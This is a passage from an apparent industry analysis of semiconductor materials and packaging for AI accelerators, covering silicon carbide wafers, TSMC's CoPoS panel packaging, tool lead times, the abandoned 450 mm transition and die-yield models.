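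Manufacturers then slice the grown crystal into wafers, which is difficult because silicon carbide is extremely hard. TrendForce reports that poor cutting leaves a wavy surface that makes a wafer useless for advanced packaging. SICC has polished its 300 mm wafers to a roughness of 0.2 nm, as smooth as its smaller ones. But a smooth wafer can still bow or warp across its width, and this gets worse as the diameter increases.

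Growers normally slice boules with wire saws. The German chipmaker Infineon (2026) has shown that its alternative, Cold Split, can separate 300 mm wafers from a boule with less waste and in much less time. Even a perfect method could get only 40 wafers from SICC's boule, 14 to 60% more than SICC expected. Thicker boules would lower the price of wafers more than better slicing would.

### From 150 mm to 300 mm

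The area of a wafer rises with the square of its diameter. Compared with a 150 mm wafer, the two larger sizes have

(200/150)² ≈ 1.78 and (300/150)² = 4

times the area. The step from 200 to 300 mm alone multiplies the area by 2.25. Infineon counts 2.3 times as many chips, because a larger circle wastes less space at its edge. SICC's 300 mm boule thickened at the same rate as its 200 mm ones, so a furnace produces 2.25 times the area in the same time. The cost per square centimetre falls if the larger furnace costs less than 2.25 times as much to run and the share of good crystal holds up.

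The earlier move from 150 mm to 200 mm silicon carbide wafers gives an idea of the pace. Showa Denko (2022), now Resonac, began mass production of 150 mm wafers in March 2022. It started shipping 200 mm samples that September, according to a company release cited by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Infineon released its first products made on 200 mm wafers in February 2025, Semiconductor Today reported. Around the same time, Parrish wrote in *A Hybrid Solution to SiC Growing Pains* that the industry in the United States and Europe was only just starting to move to 200 mm.

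SICC earned more than half its revenue from 200 mm wafers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, according to 证券时报's *天岳先进：三季度8英寸收入过半，AI应用拓展中长期增长极*. That was four years after Resonac's samples. This interval compares two different companies, and SICC was ahead of most, with 51.3% of the world market for 200 mm wafers in 2025. The industry as a whole is taking longer than four years to switch to them.

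The 300 mm silicon carbide wafer is at a much earlier stage. SICC took 18 months to enlarge its boules from 200 mm to 300 mm. After showing the result in 2024, it expected small production volumes in 2027. In October 2026, 证券时报 still described SICC's 300 mm work as groundwork for future markets. Infineon announced in November 2026 that it had made the first working power devices on 300 mm silicon carbide, using its existing silicon equipment. It intends to agree the production ramp with customers and partners, and gave no date for it. Two weeks earlier, it had committed about €1.1 billion to high-volume production on 300 mm gallium nitride wafers.

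Demand for 200 mm wafers may now be slowing work on 300 mm wafers. In September 2025, Huang and Wang's *12-inch SiC substrates poised for two-phase entry onto CoWoS packaging* described two years of falling prices for 200 mm wafers and an industry hoping for new business from AI packaging. By the second quarter of 2026, 200 mm wafers were in short supply, partly because AI data centres needed power chips, and 证券时报 found no sign in October that the gap was closing. A grower with a waiting list for 200 mm wafers has little reason to risk money on 300 mm. Resonac, which announced its own 300 mm wafer in September 2026, will expand 200 mm output first and decide about 300 mm when it sees what customers want. But customers can hardly plan a product around a wafer with no price or delivery date.

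### Why packaging needs the largest size

A maker of power chips can use any of these diameters, because its chips are only a few millimetres across. Interposers are much larger, so the diameter limits how many fit on a wafer. Wolfspeed, the American grower, has shown a concept for a silicon carbide interposer 100 mm square. Only one fits on a 150 mm or 200 mm wafer, because two side by side would need a circle 224 mm across. A 300 mm wafer holds four, so moving from 200 mm to 300 mm gives a packaging firm four times as many interposers per wafer from 2.25 times the area. An interposer 110 mm square, about the size TSMC plans for 2028, would not fit on a 150 mm wafer.

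In *Wolfspeed’s 300 mm Silicon Carbide Technology as a Materials Foundation*, Balkas (2026) argues that a 300 mm wafer can be processed with the tools already in chip factories and wafer-level packaging lines. With a smaller wafer, a packaging firm would have to convert or duplicate part of its line before it could run a serious trial.

A silicon carbide wafer is still round, so it has the same limits on package size and wafer use that SemiAnalysis (2026) attributes to round interposers. Companies that adopt silicon carbide for their packages do so because it conducts heat well.

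### How much heat it would move

Balkas puts the thermal conductivity of single-crystal silicon carbide at 370 to 490 watts per metre per degree (W/m·K), up to three times that of silicon. Whether this helps depends on where the material sits. For heat flowing straight through a layer, the temperature difference between its faces is

ΔT = qt / k,

where q is the heat flowing through each unit of area, t the thickness and k the conductivity. Suppose a processor gives off 1 watt per square millimetre and all of it passes down through an interposer 0.1 mm thick. The difference is about 0.7 °C if the interposer is silicon, with k around 150, and 0.25 °C if it is silicon carbide, with k around 400. The saving is under half a degree, and in practice most of the heat leaves upwards, towards the cooler. An interposer of silicon carbide would have to earn its price by spreading heat sideways from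 hot spots, or through its stiffness and electrical properties.

A heat spreader on top of the processor is a more natural use, and it is easier to make because it needs no fine wiring. Silicon carbide has to compete there with copper, which is cheap and conducts about 400 W/m·K, but it expands much less than copper when it warms up, so it puts less strain on the silicon below. The American materials company Coherent says its wafers spread heat up to 25% better than current solutions, which is useful but far less than a threefold improvement.

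### The reports about Nvidia and TSMC

Two stories in September 2025 brought wide attention to the idea of using silicon carbide in chip packaging. TrendForce relayed reports that TSMC was working with equipment makers and materials suppliers on 300 mm single-crystal silicon carbide. TSMC would first use the ordinary, electrically conductive kind as a heat-conducting base, and might later use a semi-insulating kind as part of the interposer. A week later, TrendForce's *Silicon Carbide Battle Rekindled by Industry Giants* (2025) cited Wealth Magazine's claim that Nvidia planned to replace silicon interposers with silicon carbide in its Rubin generation.

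Neither story quoted Nvidia or TSMC, and the details varied as other outlets repeated them. *Switch Heat Dissipation Materials! Silicon Carbide Substrate Demand Set to Explode!*, a page by XKH Semitech, which sells silicon carbide wafers, cited supply-chain sources for a different plan, in which the first Rubin would still use silicon and the switch to silicon carbide would come in 2027. Power Electronics News presented TSMC's interest as settled strategy. A year later, 聯合新聞網's *玻璃基板概念股全噴漲停！群創、友達搶進 專家示警：1環節卡死恐白忙* repeated the 2025 account of TSMC's request almost point for point, including the wavy surfaces. Agreement among these articles is weak evidence, since they probably rely on the same few sources.

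The claim about Rubin was almost certainly wrong for the version that shipped in 2026. Rubin was moving into mass production by April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), but the expected wafer suppliers had only reached first crystals and feasibility studies. Wolfspeed (2026) had made its first 300 mm single-crystal wafer that January. In March it said the material could support AI packaging "by the end of this decade" and that it was assessing technical feasibility with chip factories, packaging firms and system designers. TechSpot's *Next-gen Nvidia Rubin prototypes begin testing with leap to chiplet design* had also reported that Rubin would use CoWoS-L, which has no full-size crystal interposer to replace.

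The claim about TSMC looks better supported now that growers have confirmed interest from packaging customers, and several growers describe the same order of uses. Semiconductor Today's *Coherent expands silicon carbide platform from 200mm to 300mm* (2025) reports that Coherent announced its 300 mm wafers in December 2025. By August 2026 Coherent was sending samples to AI chip companies, mainly for heat spreaders, according to Semiconductor Today's *Coherent sampling 300mm high-thermal-conductivity silicon carbide* (2026). SICC told investors in September that it was working with customers on both package cooling and interposers, according to 第一财经's *天岳先进：已围绕先进封装散热中介层等方向持续布局* (2026). None of these companies has named a customer or announced a volume order.

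The Taiwanese grower Taisic gave the most detailed account. 聯合新聞網's *盛新材料突破長晶 12吋SiC晶球亮相、2027年啟動擴產* reports that Taisic started a two-year, government-backed 300 mm project in May 2026, showed a boule in September and has begun sharing test data with packaging customers. Its general manager said that conductive wafers are good enough for some uses, such as carriers, but that an interposer may need semi-insulating wafers. Taisic makes those mainly at 100 and 150 mm, and a customer has only now asked for 200 mm. For Taisic at least, the interposer is further off than the heat spreader because of supply as well as design.

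Coherent's samples went only to selected partners, so they were not quite commercially available. Even if the adoption lag started in August 2026, the four-year median from past cases would put volume production of the first accelerator with silicon carbide in 2030. That agrees with Wolfspeed's date, although the median comes only from technologies that succeeded.

TSMC has meanwhile secured more silicon interposers for CoWoS. In October 2026 GlobalFoundries (2026) agreed to make them at its factory in New York State, in a deal that CNA's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC* values at $2 billion. The initial term is five years, so TSMC expects to need silicon interposers until at least late 2031. Silicon carbide could still be used in the hottest products before then. Even though silicon is a completely familiar material, GlobalFoundries expects its volume ramp to begin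 in the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months after signing.

### Cheaper versions, and how many furnaces

Some growers are trying to use less of the expensive crystal. Sumitomo Metal Mining bonds a very thin layer of single-crystal silicon carbide to a cheaper base and has sent 300 mm samples to chipmakers, as 鉅亨網's *AI散熱需求催油門 12吋SiC發展加速 單晶、多晶、鍵合三路競逐* (2026) reports. A Chinese company, 泰坦未来, offers 300 mm wafers of polycrystalline silicon carbide, which is made up of many small crystals. Bonding suits power devices, where the current flows through the thin top layer. It helps less with cooling, because heat also has to pass through the base, and the boundaries between small crystals slow it.

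Furnace capacity looks like a smaller obstacle than price or quality. The 10% threshold for production-scale use came to about 60,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. Growers would need 1,700 to 2,400 boules a year to make that many silicon carbide wafers, at 25 to 35 wafers a boule. If a furnace finished one boule every two weeks and every wafer were good, 66 to 92 furnaces would be enough. Taisic alone has about 65, although it runs only half to two-thirds of them and uses them mostly for smaller wafers.

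The analyst Andrew Lu, in 鉅亨網's *台積電傳將「玻璃中介層」作為未來十年重大決策！對英特爾EMIB形成壓力*, expects CoWoS capacity to grow to 360,000 wafers a month in 2028. Supplying a tenth of that would take roughly 475 to 665 furnaces on the same generous assumptions, and several times more if most early wafers failed inspection. Taisic says one floor of its next factory has room for 200 furnaces. A group of growers could build the 475 to 665 within a few years if they had firm orders.

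### Indium phosphide, diamond and atom-thin channels

Indium phosphide is the usual material for the lasers in optical links between accelerators, because silicon emits light very poorly. Makers have long used wafers of 50 to 100 mm, and Coherent announced production on 150 mm wafers in 2024. Small wafers are less of a problem for lasers than for packaging. A laser covers well under a square millimetre, so thousands fit on a 100 mm wafer. Supply is a bigger problem than wafer size, because a handful of companies grow most of the crystal. They include Sumitomo Electric in Japan and AXT, which manufactures in China and has needed Chinese export permits since 2025. Makers still need to raise output and move more laser production to 150 mm wafers.

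Diamond conducts heat better than any other bulk material. Power Electronics News puts its conductivity at about 1,000 to 2,200 W/m·K, two to five times that of silicon carbide. But diamond is difficult to grow over a large area. Diamond Foundry, an American grower, announced a single-crystal wafer 100 mm across in 2023, and in 2025 TrendForce described 300 mm diamond as too expensive and technically immature. A heat spreader for a single 800 mm² die needs a piece only about 28 mm square, so diamond could enter accelerators in small pieces long before anyone sells a 300 mm diamond wafer. Suppliers would still have to lower the price and bond each piece to a chip without leaving a layer that blocks heat.

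Atom-thin, or 2D, materials such as molybdenum disulphide would replace the silicon in a transistor's channel. They need no new kind of wafer, because chipmakers would put them on ordinary 300 mm silicon as a film one or a few molecules thick. Research centres have already done this, but chipmakers still need to make the film uniform across the whole wafer and check it at production speed. *Metrology for 2D materials* reviews the available measurements for the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the successor to the ITRS. It finds no universal method yet and describes the move from laboratory to factory as just beginning. The IRDS nevertheless forecasts 2D channels in high-volume manufacturing within the next decade, mainly in extremely small or low-power devices. The ITRS forecast III–V channels by 2019, but accelerators still lack them.

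## Building tools and converting production lines

Even after suppliers can deliver a new material, a chipmaker needs tools that can process it. Most machines in a chip factory could handle a silicon wafer with an atom-thin film, because the wafer keeps its size and shape. A square panel won't fit into a machine built for round wafers. TSMC is preparing to move from wafers to panels with CoPoS, the successor to its CoWoS packaging, and needs new or altered machines for most of the steps.

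TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said it takes more than five years to develop a technology, prepare the capacity and reach high volume (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He put the figure for A14, a coming generation of transistors, at five to seven years. Packaging can be quicker, but its tools go through the same stages.

### From prototype tool to working line

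A toolmaker's first prototype, the alpha tool, has to show that the machine can perform its step. The beta tool is an improved version that a chipmaker tests in its own factory to learn how many parts it handles in an hour, how often it breaks down and how much dirt it leaves behind. The toolmaker then finalizes the design and builds production models in quantity. The ITRS model allows about a year between the alpha tool and the production model, and another one to two years until first production.

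The chipmaker then has to order the machines and wait. In July 2026, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, put the lead time for packaging tools at seven to nine months or more. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, lead times that had been three to six months had grown to as much as eight by October. The estimates differ slightly, but both suggest that a tool ordered in late 2026 would arrive in mid-2027.

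Before a delivered tool can be used, technicians connect it to power, gases and vacuum, then run test wafers until the results are right. When every tool has passed, engineers send complete test products through the whole line, because small errors in separate steps can add up.

TSMC's second chip factory in Arizona shows roughly how long this work takes. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the building was complete. 聯合新聞網 reported that in mid-October TSMC was moving in and installing tools, and expected production in the third quarter of 2027. That left about 9 to 11 months for the rest of installation and qualification. On that schedule, production will start at least 14 months after the building was finished.

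Adding eight months for delivery gives about 17 to 19 months from order to production, if the tools already exist and the building is ready. GlobalFoundries allowed about the same, 15 to 20 months, for making silicon interposers in its existing factory.

Other projects take longer even with familiar technology. On 13 November 2026 the Taiwanese packaging firm Xintec agreed to build a line inside a TSMC site for the last part of CoWoS, mounting the assembly on its substrate. Qian reports in *TSMC Rises Nearly 1% Pre-Market* that production should start in 2029, more than two years later. Neither company has explained how much of that time is needed for the tools and how much depends on space or demand.

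### Existing tools, a converted line or a new plant

A company can introduce a new process most quickly by running it on tools it already has. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips, and it shifts work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. Infineon made its first devices on 300 mm silicon carbide with its silicon equipment. This works only when the new wafer is close to the old one in size, shape and chemistry.

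If the new part is too different, a company can convert a line by keeping the building and replacing the tools that cannot do the new work. Innolux, a Taiwanese display maker, turned a display line into a panel-level packaging line. According to 聯合新聞網, it passed its customer's tests and began shipping in the second quarter of 2025, and by March 2026 its monthly shipments were ten times the 2025 level. TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026) points out that such lines have already paid for themselves, and that display makers have worked with large sheets of glass for decades.

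Innolux started with a simpler kind of packaging, in which the chips go onto the panel first and the wiring goes on top. A flaw in the wiring then ruins a good chip, a loss the maker can afford if the chip is cheap. An accelerator contains several expensive dies and memory stacks, so its packager would rather finish and check the wiring before attaching them.

Sometimes a manufacturer can reuse only the building. TSMC plans to wind down two old factories, which process 150 mm and 200 mm wafers, and use the space for leading-edge work. That saves construction time, but TSMC still has to buy and install almost everything inside.

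Building a new plant takes longest. Wei allows two to three years to build a chip factory and one to two more to ramp it up, or three to five in total. The time from announcement to production can be much shorter. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm factory in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, less than 21 months later. TSMC had presumably done some of the work before the announcement.

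A company can have a production line and still lack customers for it. Powertech, another Taiwanese packaging firm, set up an experimental panel line in 2016 and plans to start volume production in mid-2027, 11 years later. For much of that time, it probably had no products large enough to need a panel. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that AMD is expected to start using Powertech's panels for a server processor, Venice, in the second half of 2027.

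### Contamination and handling

Chip factories have to keep certain elements away from their transistors. Sodium, which ordinary glass contains, can drift through a transistor's gate insulator and change the voltage at which the transistor switches, so glassmakers supply the electronics industry with nearly sodium-free glass. Tiny amounts of gallium or arsenic change how silicon conducts, so a factory that starts to process gallium arsenide usually has to reserve some tools for it. Reserved tools add to the cost of a new material because they take up floor space and stand idle whenever there isn't enough of the material to process.

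Packaging lines are less sensitive, since the transistors arrive finished and under protective layers. Chipped glass panels are a bigger worry there, because the fragments can damage other parts and the line has to stop while someone cleans the machine.

Differences in shape, thickness and transparency cause more trouble. A standard 300 mm silicon wafer is 0.775 mm thick, and toolmakers design robot arms, carrying boxes and vacuum plates for wafers of that size. Many sensors detect a wafer by the light it blocks, so they can miss clear glass or semi-insulating silicon carbide. Machines often coat a wafer by dripping liquid onto it and spinning it. On a square panel, this leaves an uneven film at the corners, so panel lines usually spread the liquid from a long slot instead.

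Panels are also heavier than wafers. A sheet of glass 310 mm square and 1 mm thick weighs about 240 g, nearly twice as much as a silicon wafer. A 620 by 750 mm sheet of the same thickness would weigh almost 1.2 kg.

### How many interposers fit on a panel

An interposer 90 mm square has an area of 8,100 mm², or about 9.5 reticles. Only five fit on a 300 mm wafer, arranged in a cross. TSMC's 310 mm square panel holds nine, in three rows of three. The shares of the area they cover are

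wafer: 5 × 8,100 / (π × 150²) ≈ 57%

panel: 9 × 8,100 / 310² ≈ 76%.

The panel therefore holds 1.8 times as many interposers. About half of the gain comes from its shape and half from its area, which is 36% larger than the wafer's. Even though the calculation leaves out the gaps that a saw needs between interposers, the panel falls well short of the 90% that its supporters often cite.

Other companies use larger panels but have not agreed on a size. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Runs Dual-Track Evaluation on CoPoS Pilot Line* (2026) relays a Korean report that Samsung is moving from panels of 600 by 600 mm to 415 by 510 mm, probably to reduce warpage. Powertech's panels measure up to 510 by 515 mm, and Taiwan's display makers use panels of up to 620 by 750 mm.

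Warpage explains why a company might choose a smaller panel. If a sheet bends evenly, with a radius of curvature R, its corners end up above or below its centre by

h = D² / 8R,

where D is the diagonal. Doubling the diagonal makes the bow four times as large. The table compares the sizes on the assumption that they all bend to the same curve.

| Wafer or panel | User | 90 mm interposers | Area covered | Bow, relative to the wafer |
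|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm wafer | TSMC (CoWoS) | 5 | 57% | 1 |
| 310 × 310 mm | TSMC (CoPoS) | 9 | 76% | 2.1 |
| 415 × 510 mm | Samsung (new size) | 20 | 77% | 4.8 |
| 510 × 515 mm | Powertech | 25 | 77% | 5.8 |
| 600 × 600 mm | Samsung (old size) | 36 | 81% | 8.0 |
| 620 × 750 mm | Taiwanese display makers | 48 | 84% | 10.5 |

For interposers of this size, TSMC's small panel already gets most of the benefit of being rectangular. A larger panel lets each machine process more interposers at a time, but it bows more, which moves parts of it out of focus and out of line when a machine prints the wiring. Samsung's change would cut the bow by 40%. TrendForce reports that suppliers have developed insulating films that harden below 180 °C, which reduces the stress that bends the panel.

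The lack of a standard panel size hurts toolmakers most. A machine's robot arms, plates and carriers have to fit the panel, so a toolmaker whose customers use four sizes has to adapt its design four times and sells fewer of each version.

### Why TSMC is building CoPoS beside CoWoS

TSMC could in principle convert its CoWoS lines to panels, but those lines are sold out. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit his customers' growth, and that he welcomed the extra supply from Intel's rival technology.

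Suppose TSMC spent nine months converting a line that makes 10,000 wafers a month. It would lose 90,000 wafers, enough for 450,000 interposers 90 mm square. If the converted line made 10,000 panels a month, its output would be higher than before by the equivalent of 8,000 wafers a month. Making up the loss would then take more than 11 months at full output, or almost two years from the start of the conversion, even with no yield or ramp-up problems. A new line costs more to set up, but TSMC can keep selling the old line's output while it builds the new one.

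TSMC seems to be taking this course. It has started with a small line, reportedly at its subsidiary VisEra. 聯合新聞網 names TSMC's packaging plant in Chiayi as a possible site for volume production, and suppliers think the company's second packaging plant in Arizona, due in 2029 or 2030, may also include CoPoS.

### The pilot line and its disputed dates

The pilot line began receiving tools in February 2026, according to *TSMC's New Tech Could Improve Performance and Cut AI Chip Costs* (ProPakistani, 2026), and the Taiwanese press expected it to be complete by June. That month, Chen (2026) reported in *Global suppliers race accelerates* that the first demonstration tools were in place at VisEra.

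TSMC is testing two sets of tools side by side, one mainly from large international suppliers and the other from Taiwanese companies, which offer lower prices and quicker support. The candidates TrendForce lists for depositing, cleaning and wiring include Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and SCREEN in the first group, and Scientech and GPTC in the second. Testing both sets takes more work, but it gives TSMC an alternative if one machine fails.

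Published dates for volume production range from 2027 to 2030:

| Source of the date | When it appeared | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese press reports | June 2025 | by 2029 |
| Wei, to investors | April 2026 | "a couple of years later" |
| Wei, to shareholders | June 2026 | very large volume in two to three years |
| ETNews, a Korean newspaper | June 2026 | 2027 at the earliest |
| TrendForce | June 2026 | second half of 2028 |
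| DIGITIMES | July 2026 | not before 2030, with glass interposers |

The Korean media's date for mass production, 2027 at the earliest, looks too early. TechNews' *韓媒曝台積電 PLP 最快 2027 年量產，台灣業界質疑時程太早，仍以 CoPoS 為首要重點* (2026) reports that people in Taiwan's industry doubted it. The date also conflicts with what Wei has said. 聯合新聞網 quotes him telling shareholders on 4 June that the pilot line existed and that very large volume was two to three years away, or mid-2028 to mid-2029. In July he told analysts that a line TSMC was building needed about another year to mature before production with customers. He did not name CoPoS, but he was answering a question about glass in packaging, and 聯合新聞網 took him to mean the CoPoS pilot line.

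TrendForce's date fits both these remarks and the ITRS model. If the tools that arrived between February and June 2026 count as alpha tools, production should follow two to three years later, between early 2028 and mid-2029. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Gears Up for CoPoS Mass Production by 2029* (2025) reported plans for a pilot line in 2026, so TSMC has kept to that part of the schedule.

DIGITIMES's later date seems to be for a different product. In the first version of CoPoS, the dies would sit on layers of fine wiring, and glass would serve as a carrier during processing. DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) ties its date to glass interposers. Ibiden, a leading Japanese substrate maker, does not expect the industry to master wiring through glass until 2030. CoPoS could therefore start in 2028 without glass in the finished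 package and add it later. But DIGITIMES also thinks TSMC is solving CoPoS's problems more slowly than expected, so some of its doubts may apply to the first version.

Outsiders have little hard evidence about when CoPoS will reach production. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* that the whole supply chain is under a gag order, so most details come from unnamed suppliers. The second half of 2028 is a reasonable estimate for first production, but it leaves almost no time for a failed tool or a second round of tests. 聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC still has to solve problems with warpage, unstable materials and immature tools.

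### How fast a mature process can grow

The growth of CoWoS shows roughly how quickly TSMC can expand once its tools work and customers are waiting. The figures for 2023 to 2025 are the year-end ranges that Epoch AI uses, and those for 2026 and 2027 combine estimates from several sources.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity at TSMC, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
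| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000 to over 130,000 |
| 2027 (forecasts and targets) | 180,000–260,000 |

Estimates for 2026 differ partly because some reflect old plans. Epoch AI estimates 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of the year. In July, Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) relayed a DIGITIMES report that TSMC had originally planned 110,000 and would now pass 130,000. Analysts cited in UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* also expect 130,000. Tom's Hardware gives over 106,000 for 2026 but doesn't specify a month. UBS's higher estimate of 160,000, reported in UDN's *ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張 瑞銀按讚11台廠*, covers all suppliers worldwide.

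TSMC's own statements support the higher figures. Chang and Chao (2026) report in *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* that the company expects capacity for CoWoS and for SoIC, its method of stacking dies, to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027. If CoWoS capacity grew by 80% a year from 70,000 wafers at the end of 2025, it would reach 126,000 at the end of 2026 and 227,000 at the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware also gives 227,000 as the 2027 target.

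At the midpoint of each range, TSMC's capacity will have grown about seven- to ninefold in three years, roughly doubling every year. This is far slower than the monthly doubling in the ITRS ramp because TSMC had to find new buildings and tools, which the ITRS factory already had.

Toolmakers are struggling to keep up with demand. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said that by July the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. TSMC normally bargains for discounts, but in 2026 it ordered at existing prices to get its tools on time. Test machines are scarce too. Nvidia's Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

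This expansion makes CoPoS harder to introduce. Analysts expect many CoWoS suppliers to make the panel tools as well, so the same companies would have to develop new machines while they catch up on orders for CoWoS machines. The expansion also raises the volume CoPoS must reach to be significant next to CoWoS. The analysts in UDN's report expect TSMC to have capacity for 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2028. To match a tenth of that, CoPoS would need about 14,400 panels a month, because each panel holds 1.8 times as many 90 mm interposers as a wafer.

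CoWoS took 11 years from its first product to reach a similar number of wafers, although it had few customers for much of that time. TSMC can now install lines much faster, and added capacity for perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 alone. To add panel capacity as quickly, it would have to order the tools most of a year ahead, possibly before customers had approved the first packages from the pilot line.

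### Why nobody paid for 450 mm wafers

When the chip industry tried to move from 300 mm to 450 mm wafers, it had a standard size, prototype tools and the support of its largest companies. In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for pilot lines in 2012. In 2011 they joined IBM and GlobalFoundries in a consortium in Albany, New York, to develop and test the tools. ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, paused its 450 mm work in late 2013 to wait for clearer demand. When the consortium wound down around the end of 2016, no company had built a production line.

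A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one. If a new tool processed as many wafers an hour as the old one, a factory would need only 44% as many tools for the same output of chips. A toolmaker would have to charge 2.25 times as much for each tool to keep its revenue, and the chipmaker would then save nothing on tools. Any saving for the chipmaker would therefore reduce the toolmaker's revenue, yet the toolmaker was supposed to pay for much of the development. Many toolmakers had already waited years to earn back what they spent on 300 mm.

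Larger wafers saved even less in lithography, because the machines print a wafer one small area at a time. A wafer with 2.25 times the area takes roughly 2.25 times as long to print.

Not all the chipmakers wanted the change either. Chiang, TSMC's former head of research, recalled in his oral history that he argued against it. Moving to 300 mm had helped TSMC pull ahead of smaller rivals, but at 450 mm it would have been competing with Intel and Samsung, which had more money and engineers for the change.

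Panels raise a similar conflict, since TSMC would need only 56% as many machines to make the same number of 90 mm interposers, if each machine processed as many panels an hour as current ones process wafers. But toolmakers can expect to sell more machines anyway, because demand for packaging is growing so fast, and the change affects only packaging lines, which cost much less to equip than chip factories. Customers also have a stronger reason to pay for panels, because their packages have become too big to fit efficiently on a wafer. Larger wafers would have made the same chips more cheaply. If demand for accelerators fell before 2028, though, TSMC would have spare CoWoS lines and much less reason to buy panel tools.

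## Raising yield

After installing the tools, a chipmaker has to get them to produce working chips. The first wafers through a new process may contain few good dies or none, and engineers can spend years raising the yield. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014) separates the loss of whole wafers to breakage or processing errors from the loss of single dies on finished wafers. A die usually fails because of a tiny flaw, such as a particle that joins two wires. Accelerators have larger dies than most chips, so each die is more likely to contain a flaw.

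### How die size and defects determine yield

Suppose that defects fall at random across a wafer, and that any one of them ruins the die it lands on. If a die has an area of A square centimetres and the wafer has an average of D defects per square centimetre, the average die has A·D defects. The share of dies with no defects at all is the yield,

Y = exp(−A·D),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Engineers call this the Poisson model. Each processor die in Nvidia's Rubin measures about 8 cm². For a die of that size,

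at 0.5 defects per cm²: Y = exp(−4) ≈ 1.8%

at 0.1 defects per cm²: Y = exp(−0.8) ≈ 45%.

A fivefold fall in defect density therefore raises the yield 25-fold. If engineers halve the density every six months, a fivefold fall takes about 2.3 halvings, or about 14 months.

Small dies are much less likely to contain a defect. A 1 cm² phone processor would yield 61% at the higher defect density and 90% at the lower one. Its maker could start selling it more than a year before an 8 cm² accelerator was worth making on the same process. This is one reason phones often get a new process first, as they did with TSMC's 5 nm generation.

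Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch can ruin several neighbouring dies and leave the rest of the wafer clean, so more dies survive than the Poisson model predicts. Leachman considers the model accurate for dies up to about 0.25 cm², or when the average die has less than one defect. For larger dies, engineers often use the negative binomial model,

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α).

The cluster parameter, α, is smaller when defects cluster more. Engineers can estimate it from inspection data as α = m²/(s² − m), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the number of defects per die. The table applies the formula to the same 8 cm² die.

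| Clustering | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| None (Poisson) | 1.8% | 45% |
| α = 5 | 5.3% | 48% |
| α = 2 | 11% | 51% |
| α = 1 | 20% | 56% |

Clustering makes the most difference early on, when the wafer has many defects. It can also make an early result look better than it is. If a maker announces a yield of 11%, an outsider using the Poisson model would calculate a defect density of 0.27 per cm². With α = 2, the true density is 0.5 per cm².

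Mature silicon processes run close to the lower density in the table. Cutress (2020) reports in *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* that TSMC's 7 nm process had 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after volume production began, and that its 5 nm process had 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020. At these densities, about half of 8 cm² dies would have no defects. Accelerator makers can also sell many of the defective dies, because they design chips with spare processing cores and switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia's H100, for example, ships with 132 of its 144 core groups switched on.

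Some yield losses are systematic rather than random. They recur in the same place on the wafer or come in bursts when a machine drifts out of adjustment. In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and Neil Berglund surveyed yields at five chip companies and found that systematic losses exceeded random ones for eight of the eleven products they analysed. The most common type was at the edge of the wafer, where it is hard to keep films even. Systematic losses are usually quicker to fix because their pattern gives engineers a clue to the cause.

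### Yield learning

Engineers call the work of raising yield "yield learning". Machines scan a sample of wafers between steps and record where the defects are. When the wafers are finished, testers check every die, and engineers compare the map of failed dies with the defect maps to see which kinds of defect cause failures. A ring of failed dies might come from a badly calibrated machine. If all the low-yield wafers passed through the same machine, engineers suspect that machine, and they may cut open a failed die to confirm the cause.

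Engineers then have to show that a proposed fix works. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) describes the usual trial. Engineers split a batch of 25 or 50 wafers just before the step they want to change. Half the wafers go through the old recipe and half through the new one. The two halves then continue together through the rest of the line, and the engineers compare their yields at the end.

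The wait for that result limits how fast yield can rise. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) lists slower yield learning among the drawbacks of a long cycle time, the time a wafer takes to get through the factory. If wafers take 12 weeks and engineers need two more to analyse them, a factory completes fewer than two rounds in six months. Halving the defects in that time requires each round to remove about 31% of those that remain. Factories run many trials in parallel, but Leachman notes that large losses hide smaller ones, which engineers discover only after dealing with the large ones.

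The number of wafers matters because yields vary even when nobody changes anything. Suppose the wafers in a batch differ by 10 percentage points, measured as a standard deviation. If engineers split a batch into groups of 12 and 13, the difference between the two averages has a typical random error of

10 × √(1/12 + 1/13) ≈ 4 points.

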